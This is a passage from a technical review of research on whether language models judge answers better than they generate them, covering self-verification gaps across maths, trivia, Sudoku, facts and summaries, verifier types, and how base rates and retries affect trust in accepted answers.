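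Arithmetic alone can also make the relative gap rise with model size. On a single problem the relative gap equals p(a − b)/s, which increases with p even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. A larger model that answers more accurately could therefore have a larger relative gap without judging any better. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise in the table, because if all problems were equally hard, going from 26% to 82% accuracy could at most triple the relative gap, and the measured figure rose ninefold. Still, the curve alone doesn't show how much of the rise comes from better judging and how much from better answering.

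Song and colleagues also report that small models cannot improve themselves in this way. They say the gap was zero or negative for nearly all verification methods in Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B. Their full results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, whose gap was never above half a point, but not well for the other two. Llama-2 7B gained over 2 points when it kept a fixed share of candidates by multiple-choice score. Qwen-2 0.5B gained 3.8 points when it kept candidates with a multiple-choice score of at least 0.7, but lost 6.6 points when the threshold was 0.8.

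The measured gap therefore depends on the prompt and the threshold as well as the model. On the same benchmark, Qwen-1.5 14B lost 5.6 points with one multiple-choice filter and gained 3.2 points with a tournament. For Qwen-1.5 7B, the scores from different methods were only weakly correlated (between 0.18 and 0.39), so the methods often rejected different candidates. Keeping only candidates that passed both a multiple-choice and a yes/no chain-of-thought check gave this model a gap of 9.0 points, compared with 7.5 and 4.0 for the two checks alone. Scoring from 1 to 10 also had a weakness, because the most common score was 10 for every model whose scores the researchers plotted.

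### Changing one model at a time

When a model judges its own answers, a larger model changes both the generator and the verifier. To separate the two, Song and colleagues paired every generator in a family with every verifier. These are the gaps in points for Qwen-2 on GSM8K, again with chain-of-thought scores:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
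| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

In each row, the generator is fixed and the gap rises with the size of the verifier. This is better evidence than the relative-gap curve that larger models judge better, because changes in the generator's accuracy can't explain the increase.

The verifier is fixed within each column, and the gap mostly falls as the generator gets stronger. Song and colleagues attribute this to errors that are harder to detect. Part of the fall is due to stronger generators having less room to improve, since the 0.5B generator is 74 points short of perfect accuracy and the 72B generator only 18. But the 72B verifier also recovers a smaller share of the missing points, about 29% for the smallest generator and 12% for the largest. That share should have risen if the verifier's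 error rates had stayed the same, so the larger generator's mistakes seem to have been harder to catch. Zhou and colleagues found the same with a measure that doesn't depend on the generator's accuracy. As generators became stronger, verifiers rejected a much smaller share of their wrong answers, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose only slightly.

The pattern was weaker in the Llama-2 family. With multiple-choice verification, the gain from the 70B verifier was slightly larger on the 13B generator's answers (9.2 points) than on the 7B generator's (8.4). Using a small verifier to save compute can also lower accuracy. The 0.5B model's verdicts reduced the 72B Qwen-2 generator's accuracy by 3.1 points.

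### Trivia and Sudoku

The researchers chose two further tasks to test predictions from theory. The first was answering 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection. They expected no gap, because a model that has never learned a fact can neither recall nor confirm it. Consistent with this prediction, the largest gain from filtering was 0.8 points and many of the gaps were slightly negative, even though accuracy ranged from 6% to 46% across the 21 models. However, the published results cover only multiple-choice verification, the method that had been less stable on mathematics, so they don't show whether a model would do better if it reasoned about a fact before giving its verdict.

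The second task was Sudoku, where solutions are easy to check. The researchers used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid, each with one solution. The verifier has to check the rows, columns and quadrants, and also that the puzzle's original numbers are still in place. The models reasoned in writing both to solve the puzzles and to check solutions.

Most of the models gained nothing from filtering. It nearly tripled Qwen-2 72B's accuracy on the puzzles, from 8.8% to 25.8%, and raised Llama-3.1 70B's from 1.7% to 7.2%. Qwen-1.5 72B gained 1.2 points. For the smaller Qwen-2 models, filtering changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Some large models didn't benefit either, and Llama-2 70B and Llama-3 70B each lost almost a point.

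Most models failed to benefit from checking their Sudoku answers, even though the check is easy and many of them had gained from judging their answers to word problems. Song and colleagues suggest that models see plenty of marked mathematics in their training data but few checked Sudoku grids, though they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The prompt may also have contributed. The worked example printed with it, which shows how to check a grid, misreads three of the 16 cells and wrongly confirms that all the original numbers are in place, although it correctly concludes that the grid is incorrect. If the models saw the example in this form, they were imitating a careless check, and smaller models may have coped with that less well.

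### Other measures of the same ability

A researcher can also test a verifier on a fixed set of candidates, without measuring how much filtering would help. Zhou and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct candidates accepted and the share of wrong candidates rejected. They drew 64 answers per problem from each generator and gave the verifier eight of them, four correct and four wrong where possible. Blind guessing and accepting every candidate both score 50% on this measure.

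Zhou and colleagues also report the gain from filtering all 64 answers, which is the same quantity as the gap. Song and colleagues' formula is undefined when the verifier rejects every candidate, because there is nothing left to average. In that case, Zhou and colleagues use the generator's ordinary accuracy, as if there had been no verifier.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives another definition, in which a verifier picks one of n sampled answers and the gap is positive if the picked answer is correct more often than a single sampled answer. The verifier in the paper's experiments is a majority vote, as in self-consistency, so no model is asked whether an answer is right. On three of the paper's mathematics test sets, the most common of 32 answers was correct more often than a single answer was on average.

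These measures give different results even for Weng's five babysitting answers. The filter has a gap of 6.7 points and a balanced accuracy of 58%. A majority vote returns $10, which is correct, so its gap is 40 points. But, as with the gift bags, a vote fails when the most common answer is wrong. If the generator had produced $10 twice and $6 three times, the gap would have been minus 40 points. Shafayat and colleagues also show that answers can agree without being correct. After long training on its own majority votes, a model gave the same final answer to almost every question.

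Balanced accuracy and the gap can disagree just as badly. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones, whichever generator they come from. Its balanced accuracy is always 80%, but its usefulness varies (invented numbers, for a single problem):

| Generator's accuracy | After filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 9% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 25.0 | 50% |
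| 95% | 98.3% | 3.3 | 66% |

The absolute gap is largest for the generator of medium ability, while the relative gap is largest for the best generator. Someone comparing three models by these figures could rank the same verifier in three different ways.

In the opposite case, the gap is large but the balanced accuracy is poor. If 60 of 100 candidates are correct and the verifier accepts only one candidate, which is correct, accuracy after filtering is 100% and the gap is 40 points, the maximum possible. Balanced accuracy is 51%, barely above guessing. Which figure matters depends on the use. If all 100 candidates answer the same problem, the system needs only one correct answer to pass the filter. With one candidate for each of 100 problems, the same verifier would leave 99 problems without an answer.

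For someone building a system, the gap on the intended generator's own candidates and the share of those candidates the verifier accepts are more relevant than balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is better for comparing verifiers, provided they all judge the same candidates.

### Base rates, easy errors and answer formats

A verifier that accepted every GSM8K answer from Qwen-2 72B would give the right verdict 82% of the time, because 82% of those answers are correct. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by giving equal weight to accuracy on correct answers and accuracy on wrong ones. *The Future of Facts* describes another remedy, subtracting the score that a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict, so if 90% of the proposed answers are correct, only accuracy above 90% counts as evidence of the ability to judge.

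Neither correction helps if the wrong candidates are too easy to reject. The 72B verifier in the Qwen-2 table added 21.6 points to the smallest model's answers but 2.3 to its own, so a test built from a weak model's mistakes would greatly overstate its usefulness with a strong generator. Errors that a researcher writes or picks at random can have the same effect. In *The Future of Facts*, models asked about past music charts were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

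Some apparent improvements have nothing to do with judging. Song and colleagues trained models on answers that had passed the models' own filter, and two of the Qwen-1.5 models became more accurate than the filtered answers they had learned from. The extra gain came from the answer format, because the marking program only recognised answers written in a required way and the models followed that format more reliably after training. Someone who measured accuracy only before and after training would have credited the whole increase to the model's judgement, which is a good reason to measure the gap directly, before any training.

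The measured gap may itself partly reflect answer formatting. The chain-of-thought prompts told the verifier to treat a solution as incorrect, or give it the lowest score, if it lacked the set phrase that introduces the final answer. Suppose 50 of 100 candidates are correct and properly formatted, 40 are wrong, and 10 reach the right number but omit the phrase, so the marking program counts them as wrong too. A verifier that only looked for the phrase would reject those 10 and raise measured accuracy from 50% to about 56% without checking any arithmetic. Marking the same candidates again with a program that accepts any format would show how much of a gap comes from formatting.

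## Tasks on which models judge better than they answer, and tasks on which they judge worse

Whether a model judges better than it answers depends on the task and on how researchers set up the comparison. Some studies compare a model's judging with its own answering, while others compare models with people. The wrong answers a model has to judge can come from the model itself, other models or the researchers, and their source affects how hard they are to reject.

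*The Future of Facts* divides the gaps between answering and judging into factual, computational and aesthetic ones. A factual gap is the difference between recalling something and recognising it, as between remembering a name and picking it from a list. A computational gap arises when a solution is hard to find but easy to check, as with Sudoku. An aesthetic gap is the ability to recognise good writing or art without being able to produce it. Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because facts have an answer key and researchers can control which ones a model has read.

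### Learning, forgetting and replacing invented facts

In *The Future of Facts*, researchers used language models to invent 150 facts about subjects such as medicine, politics and religion. One was that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The researchers then trained eight open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families, on ten paraphrases of each fact. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to name the cure and, separately, to say whether Hoibalbali was the cure. The training text contained only statements, so the models had practised neither task.

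In every family, the models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, they judged answers well above chance but could produce almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, and faster in larger models, but Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end.

The researchers asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a habit of saying yes doesn't explain this result. They also checked that the models hadn't started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for real diseases such as malaria. That test is fairly easy, though, because a model that knows about malaria could reject an invented drug for it and still accept the wrong invented drug for Blue Striped Axzazari.

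The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost the ability to produce the invented facts, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and then levelled off. Larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to confirm them. A model used as a verifier can therefore recognise an answer that it once learned but can no longer produce.

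Replacing a fact had the opposite effect. When the researchers rewrote every paraphrase with a new answer, the models began to generate the new answer and almost stopped generating the old one, but when asked to judge, they accepted both. Nothing in the training text marked the old answer as wrong, and the same is true of most real updates. This fits the theoretical result that a detector needs examples labelled as wrong. A verifier may therefore approve an out-of-date answer that the same model would no longer generate.

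### Real facts in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Researchers can't control what commercial models are trained on, but they can compare facts that get more coverage with facts that get less. *The Future of Facts* reports tests of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families on closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. To create wrong candidate answers, the researchers changed the prices by up to 2%, the scores by up to 10 points and two of the five main lottery numbers.

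The models could neither produce nor judge the most obscure facts, and did both well on recent share prices. Between these extremes, they judged better than they answered. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. Suppose Alice remembers the score of such a game correctly and Bob gets it wrong. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it would accept only Alice's score about 70% of the time and only Bob's about 2% of the time. Otherwise it would accept both or neither.

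These figures overstate the gap, because a model that guesses gets half of its verdicts right but almost none of its answers. The table below gives averages over the three kinds of fact. The last column gives the score a model would get if it judged correctly every fact it could recall and guessed on the rest. For GPT 5.4, this is 45% plus half of the remaining 55%.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct verdicts | Expected from recall and guessing |
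|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |

No model beats the last column by more than a point, so these averages provide no evidence that the models recognise facts they can't recall. The paper lists the largest gap in the table, 39 points, for GPT 5.4 nano, although its verdicts were worse than coin flips. It refused many of the questions that asked for an answer, but no model ever refused to give a verdict.

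The basketball result holds up better. On the games from around 2013, recall and guessing would give 75% correct verdicts, and GPT 5.4 averaged 84%. The gap is about nine points, though the underlying figures have margins of error of five to seven points. An average over all the facts can hide a gap like this if the model does worse than guessing on others.

Raising reasoning effort from low to medium changed the share of factual questions the models answered correctly by at most one percentage point. It changed their verdicts more, especially those of the smaller OpenAI models. At medium effort, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 91% of correct statements, up from 71%, but it also accepted 57% of incorrect ones, up from 46%. Its overall accuracy as a judge rose by only about four percentage points, so most of the change was a greater tendency to accept statements.

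### Why trivia showed no gap

Song and colleagues found almost no gain when models filtered their own answers to Natural Questions. *The Future of Facts* suggests that the models had seen these facts often enough for their answering and judging abilities to converge. But the most accurate model in that experiment answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so the models hadn't learned most of the facts well. The explanation could still hold if they had learned most facts either thoroughly or hardly at all. Testing that would require knowing how often each fact appeared in the training data.

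A simpler explanation is that the two experiments used different wrong candidates. Song and colleagues' models judged their own mistakes, which had been plausible enough for them to generate, whereas GPT 5.4 judged scores that researchers had altered. If GPT 5.4 rejected its own wrong basketball scores as reliably as the altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. If it accepted 70% of its own wrong scores (an invented figure), its accuracy would rise only to 53%. A model could therefore settle other people's factual disputes well but still miss many of its own errors.

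Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had models generate several answers to a question and then pick the best one. The researchers compared the picked answer with a random answer from the same list. This comparison needs no correction for guessing, because a model that picked blindly would get the same score for judging as for answering.

On nearly 18,000 TriviaQA questions, picking raised the accuracy of Llama-2 70B from 53.2% to 56.4%. This was one of only two statistically significant gains in 56 tests on four benchmarks, both on TriviaQA. That may be partly because TriviaQA has far more questions than the other three, which makes small differences easier to detect. Llama-3 70B gained 1.1 points, which was not significant.

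Llama-2 7B fell from 37.1% to 20.2%. Ignorance alone wouldn't cause this, since always picking the first answer would have matched the random score. Unusable replies may have contributed, because Jiang and colleagues scored them as the worst answer on the list, but such replies were rare in most of their tests. Overall, these results agree with those on Natural Questions in showing that judging trivia adds little when the wrong answers are a model's own.

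### Mathematics and other reasoning problems

Picking from a list of their own answers also did little to help models with school mathematics. On GSM8K, Jiang and colleagues measured a gain of 2.2 points for Llama-2 70B, a gain of 1.1 points for Llama-3 70B and a loss of 3.6 points for Llama-3 8B. The gains are about as large as the 2.1-point gain that Song and colleagues found when the largest Qwen-2 model filtered its own answers.

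Jiang and colleagues conclude that models are not reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at generating them. They treated "no better" as the default hypothesis, so a test too small to detect a gain counts as support for that hypothesis. Llama-3 70B improved slightly on all four benchmarks, but none of its gains was significant. The evidence against large gains for these models is therefore stronger than the evidence against small ones. Adding worked examples and chain-of-thought demonstrations did not change the finding.

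Zhou and colleagues better explain why verdicts on reasoning problems succeed or fail. They used 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about written passages. Each of 15 models judged answers from all 15, so the results mainly show how well models judge other models' answers and are weaker evidence of whether a model judges better than it answers.

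They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. On easier problems, verifiers accepted more of the correct candidates, but their ability to reject wrong ones followed no clear trend. The verifiers' written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the candidate's. This may explain why they rejected more correct candidates on hard problems, where their own answers are more likely to be wrong. In a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on hard problems, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

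So these verifiers often didn't use an easier way to reach a verdict, even where one might have existed. Their method can also do worse than guessing. Suppose a question has the options "yes", "no" and "uncertain", and the verifier always chooses a wrong one. It then rejects every correct candidate, and it rejects a wrong candidate only when it chose the other wrong option, about half the time. Its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues use this to explain why verifiers scored below 50% on hard problems with only three or four options.

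Errors are harder to catch when they come from a strong generator. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Answers from weak generators more often contained contradictions or arithmetic mistakes, or lacked a final answer. A strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which leaves fewer visible faults.

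Zhou and colleagues repeated these tests with two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict. These models also accepted more correct answers on easier problems and were worse at catching errors made by strong generators. Unlike the ordinary models, they became better at rejecting wrong answers as problems got easier. Longer reasoning seems to help with checking when the problem is easy enough for the verifier.

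### When a stronger verifier adds little

Models that solve more problems are generally better verifiers, but Zhou and colleagues found that the relationship depends on how hard the problems are. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's solving ability. On harder problems, it soon levelled off. In one group of hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers.

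Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, but their judging accuracy on those problems differed by about 10 points. A model can solve a problem and still mark a well-argued wrong answer as correct. Its benchmark score therefore doesn't fully predict how well it will judge answers to the same questions.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as filters. GPT-4o's advantage shrank in three situations:

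- On easy problems, even the weaker verifier recognised most correct answers.
- On the hardest problems, greater solving ability hardly improved the verdicts.
- With strong generators, both verifiers missed many of the errors.

The choice of verifier mattered less in these cases because neither filter helped much. Both typically raised accuracy by 10 points or less, so the results don't show that the smaller model is a worthwhile substitute for the larger one.

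Filtering helped most when the generator was fairly weak and the problems were not too hard. On 181 mathematics problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 points below Gemma2-27B before filtering and 2.5 points below it after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. Across whole subjects, filtering closed less of the gap between a weaker and a stronger generator, usually 30–50%.

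### Puzzles and plans

Models ought to judge answers better than they produce them on puzzles with a simple mechanical check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 on three kinds of problem. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24, such as 8 × 3 × 1 × 1. In graph colouring, the task is to colour a set of points so that no two connected points match. In the planning problems, it is to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as rearranging a set of blocks.

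Depending on the task, a verifier only has to work out an expression, look at each connection or follow the actions in order to check an answer. GPT-4 wrote an answer and judged it in a separate call. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with its previous attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In almost every domain, the final results were worse than GPT-4's first answers, partly because it often rejected correct solutions. Results improved substantially when an ordinary program did the checking.

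The program's success confirms that the checks were easy for a computer, so the problem was that GPT-4 did not do them reliably. Most models had the same difficulty with Song and colleagues' Sudoku grids, though a few large ones gained from checking them. GPT-4's lower final score doesn't by itself show that it judged worse than it answered, because its loop combined judging with rewriting.

Stechly and colleagues argue that if language models do something closer to approximate retrieval, roughly reproducing patterns from their training text, the computational difficulty of a task should be largely irrelevant. Their results fit this view, but they also fit a model that tries to check every connection and occasionally misreads one, since one misreading is enough to make it reject a correct colouring. We would need to examine the individual checks to find out which happened. A model that works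 through each connection in writing might also do better than GPT-4 did, so this result from an early model shouldn't be treated as a permanent limit.

### Summaries, dialogue and open-ended instructions

Models seem to judge worst in some tests of written language. *The Generative AI Paradox* compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 datasets, including dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension and common sense. In the "selective" test, each task came in two forms, writing an answer and choosing one from a list. Crowd workers marked the written answers. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model wrote better answers than people but chose answers less accurately than people did, and on seven, both models did.

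Accuracy depended heavily on the wrong options, which came from the datasets or the researchers. When GPT-4 had to choose a summary of a news article, it got 100% right if the wrong summaries were about something else. When they were subtly wrong, its accuracy fell to 19%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. People remained accurate in both cases. Since crowd workers rated GPT-4's written responses highly for correctness, this is probably the clearest case of a model judging much worse than it writes. But the wrong options were chosen to be difficult and may differ from the mistakes GPT-4 would make itself.

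In the "interrogative" test, a model wrote a text and then answered questions about it. GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then said the story mentioned only one design being sketched. Both models tested often made errors like this, and people who read the same texts did better. The researchers assumed that people would also do well on texts they had written themselves, but did not test this.

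Much of the apparent conflict with the other studies comes from the comparison with people. Suppose a model writes acceptable answers 90% of the time and chooses correctly 92% of the time, while people score 80% and 98% (invented numbers). The model judges slightly better than it writes, but the results still support the paradox because people write worse than the model and judge better. Marking can also widen the difference, because many replies to a line of dialogue may be acceptable but only one option on the list counts as right.

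*The Future of Facts* explains the conflict by saying that the paradox concerns a different class of task, but it leaves open why the gaps point in opposite directions. The type of task probably matters, but the use of people as the standard and the choice of wrong options seem at least as important.

Good style is harder to test because there is no answer key, so the results depend on the preferences of whoever scores the answers. Jiang and colleagues included 160 open-ended instructions from the MT-Bench benchmark, with GPT-4 scoring the answers out of 10. When five Llama base models chose among their own answers, their average scores changed by between −0.12 and +0.14, and none of the gains was significant. *The Future of Facts* cites earlier work in which models preferred text from stronger models to their own, though they couldn't match its quality. Both findings can hold because a large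 difference between two models' writing may be easier to notice than a small one among several drafts from the same model.

### The direction of the gap by task

Most of the evidence about models judging their own answers comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, before long reasoning became common. The first three rows below cover newer models.

| Task | Direction of the gap | Comparison, and source of wrong candidates | Evidence |
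|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, partly learned or partly forgotten | Models judge better | Model with itself; researchers | *The Future of Facts*: same order of learning in four model families |
| Facts that have been replaced | Models judge worse | Model with itself; the old answers | *The Future of Facts*: models generate the new answer but accept both |
| Basketball scores from around 2013 | GPT 5.4 judges better | Model with itself; researchers | *The Future of Facts*: about nine points above recall and guessing |
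| Trivia | Little or no gap, with a large loss for one small model | Model with itself; the model | Song and colleagues: at most 0.8 points gained; Jiang and colleagues: 3.2 points gained by Llama-2 70B |
| School mathematics | Small gains for larger models | Model with itself; the model | Jiang and colleagues: −3.6 to +2.2 points for Llama base models |
| Harder reasoning problems | Depends on the problem and the generator | Verifiers with one another; 15 models | Zhou and colleagues: one verifier rejects 68% of a weak generator's errors and 17% of a strong one's |
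| Puzzles and plans | Usually no gain or a loss, with exceptions among large models | Model with itself; the model | Stechly and colleagues: self-critique lowers GPT-4's results in almost all domains |
| Summaries and dialogue | Models judge worse than people who write no better | Models with people; datasets and researchers | *The Generative AI Paradox*: GPT-4 falls from 100% to 19% with subtly wrong summaries |
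| Open-ended instructions | No clear gap | Model with itself; the model | Jiang and colleagues: changes of at most 0.14 on a ten-point scale |

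## The judging stage: kinds of verifier and the effect of their errors

In most of the experiments so far, the verifier was a language model prompted for a verdict. Test suites, formal proof checkers and trained scorers differ in the inputs they need, how much information they return and the mistakes they make. How much their mistakes matter depends on how many of the candidates are wrong.

### What each kind takes in and returns

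| Verifier | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | A program, plus inputs with their expected results | Pass or fail for each test, with any error messages |
| Formal proof checker | A statement and a proof, both in a formal language | Acceptance, or the place where the proof fails |
| Trained scorer | A problem and a candidate | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Step-by-step scorer | A problem and a candidate divided into steps | A number for each step |
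| Reasoning verifier | A problem and a candidate | A written check, then a verdict or a number |
| Panel | The same input for every member | One verdict based on several |

Test suites and proof checkers are ordinary programs. A test suite is reliable for the inputs it tries but gives no information about the rest. A sorting program that crashes on an empty list passes if no test includes one. A formal proof checker covers every case because it checks each step of the proof against fixed rules.

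Besides a verdict, these programs can return information that helps whoever has to fix the candidate. Rocq, a proof checker often used to verify software, stops at the first error, and its command-line message doesn't show what remained to be proved at that point. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that adds this information and temporarily skips the faulty part of a proof to look for later errors. The agent succeeded in 90.9% of attempts with both additions and 86.8% with neither. On theorems that both versions could prove, the additions also cut the cost by about a quarter.

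A trained scorer is a language model turned into a classifier. Cobbe and colleagues popularised the method in 2021 with GSM8K. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual recipe, which is to collect solutions from a generator and train the model to output a number near 1 for correct solutions and near 0 for incorrect ones. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues trained scorers on individual steps, so that a low number could show where a solution went wrong. Both kinds of scorer output numbers without explanations.

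An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a verifier that gives a score without reasons can miss an error. In a word problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix for $10 a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off as a bundle. A candidate solution took $10 as the price of Hulu and Disney Plus together, so it priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16 and concluded that Tim saves $42 instead of $34. A trained scorer gave this solution 0.999. A verifier that wrote out its reasoning recalculated the price of the bundle, found the mistake and gave the solution 0.0015.

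After the written check, the prompt asks this second verifier whether the answer is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes". Since a written check can itself contain mistakes, Zhang and colleagues generate K of them and take the average:

r(x, y) = (1/K) × [ p(Yes | x, y, v₁) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K) ],

where x is the problem, y the candidate and v₁, …, v_K the written checks. They used K = 32. With this verifier choosing among 16 candidates from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4%.

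On harder competition problems, the reasoning verifier matched the trained scorer's best result with 6.4 times fewer candidates. That comparison leaves out the computation used for judging. The scorer reads each of its 32 candidates once, while the reasoning verifier writes 32 checks for each of its five or so, about 160 in all. Zhang and colleagues also prompted a model with no verifier training to check the solutions. It did worse than the trained verifiers, although it also wrote 32 checks per candidate. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may need less special training to judge well.

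A panel combines separate verdicts. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses one to mark proofs in theoretical computer science. Gemini 3.1 Flash judges each proof four times, and the proof passes if at least three of the verdicts are positive. Requiring three positive verdicts instead of two makes false acceptances rarer and false rejections more common.

### How far to trust an accepted answer

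Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If 30 of 100 candidates are correct, it accepts on average 27 of them and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so 66% of accepted answers are right. If only 3 of the 100 are correct, it accepts on average 2.7 of them and 19.4 of the 97 wrong ones, so only 12% of accepted answers are right. The verifier's error rates are the same in both cases, but accepted answers are less reliable in the second because fewer candidates were correct to begin with.

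When a verifier accepts a candidate, the odds that it is correct change by a factor of a/b, the acceptance rate for correct candidates divided by the rate for wrong ones. Here a/b is 4.5, so odds of 3 to 97 become 13.5 to 97, which is the 12% above. Accepting every correct candidate would raise this only to 13%. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct, the verifier would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 20% to about 0.3%. On hard problems, a designer usually gains more by reducing false acceptances than by reducing false rejections.

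The same calculation applies to scores. Zhang and colleagues trained their scorers on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If such a scorer is well calibrated on that mixture, a solution with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of being correct when half the candidates are correct, but only about a 22% chance when 3% are.

Many systems respond to a rejection by generating another candidate. On a problem that the generator can't solve, every candidate is wrong, and this verifier rejects each one with probability 80%. The chance of ten rejections in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the system has about an 89% chance of accepting a wrong answer within ten tries. This assumes that the verifier's errors are independent. If the generator repeated the same wrong answer and the verifier always gave it the same verdict, the chance would stay at 20%. Real systems probably fall in between,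 since generators often repeat their mistakes but word them differently.

Retrying can therefore make a system's output less reliable even as it solves more problems. Suppose there are 100 problems. On half of them, 60% of candidates are correct, and on the other half none are. The same verifier gives these results, again assuming independent errors:

| | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Share of returned answers that are correct |
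|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 27 | 14 | 66% |
| Up to ten tries | 44 | 51 | 46% |

The extra tries add 17 correct answers and 37 wrong ones. Most of the wrong ones come from the unsolvable problems, where a perfect verifier would have kept rejecting candidates until the system stopped without answering.

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that resampling can improve accuracy indefinitely only if the verifier is perfect. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong candidates, and drawing more samples doesn't reduce the chance that an accepted one is wrong. On two collections of programming problems with incomplete tests, they found that programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the tests and still be wrong. They conclude that a weak model can't match a sufficiently strong one by resampling, however many attempts it makes. They estimate that when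 a wrong answer is worse than no answer, the best number of samples can be below ten.

A panel, which combines several verdicts on each candidate, may reduce these errors without a better model. If the verifier above gives four independent verdicts and the system requires three acceptances, it accepts 95% of correct candidates and only 2.7% of wrong ones. With 3% of candidates correct, an accepted answer is right 52% of the time instead of 12%. But four calls to one model are unlikely to be independent. If the model accepts the same fifth of wrong candidates on every call and always rejects the rest, the panel also accepts a fifth of them, using four times as many calls. Repeated votes only help with errors that vary from call to call, so catching consistent errors requires a different kind of verifier.

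### Why the same weights can judge better in a separate call

A verifier with the same weights as the generator can still reach a different verdict if its context is different. When a model checks its work at the end of a long chain of thought, its context includes every false start and claim it made along the way. A separate call can include only the problem and the finished solution.

Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics, has a separate verifier because separating a model's final output from its thinking, and adding well-chosen prompts, enabled the model to recognise flaws it had overlooked while generating. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports this observation and offers two possible explanations. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it has to produce a solution. A long chain of thought may also give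 misleading support to a wrong solution, raising the probability that the model assigns to it.

The second could happen if a model assumes early in its thinking that a function is continuous, then writes a dozen sentences that treat this as settled. A verifier that sees only the solution finds the claim stated once, without proof, and is more likely to check whether it is true.

Feng and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. They changed the prompts when they removed the chain of thought, so their observation doesn't show how much each change contributed. One test would be to give two fresh verifiers the same prompt and solution, but include the chain of thought for only one. If that verifier missed more flaws, the chain of thought would be at least part of the cause.

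Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own partly written answer. The 14 models tested often corrected an error in the user's message but carried on past the same error in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models could recognise the mistake but didn't start looking for it. Tsui attributes this failure to training examples written by people, which mostly show finished, correct answers and rarely show someone fixing a mistake.

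This explanation differs from the two that Feng and colleagues propose, and all three could be true. Whichever matters most, the remedy is roughly to start a new call, leave out the thinking and present the candidate as something to be checked. But if the solution omits a calculation that was in the thinking, the verifier must redo it or reject a correct step. A new call also can't supply knowledge that isn't in the weights.

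### Model judges on research-level proofs

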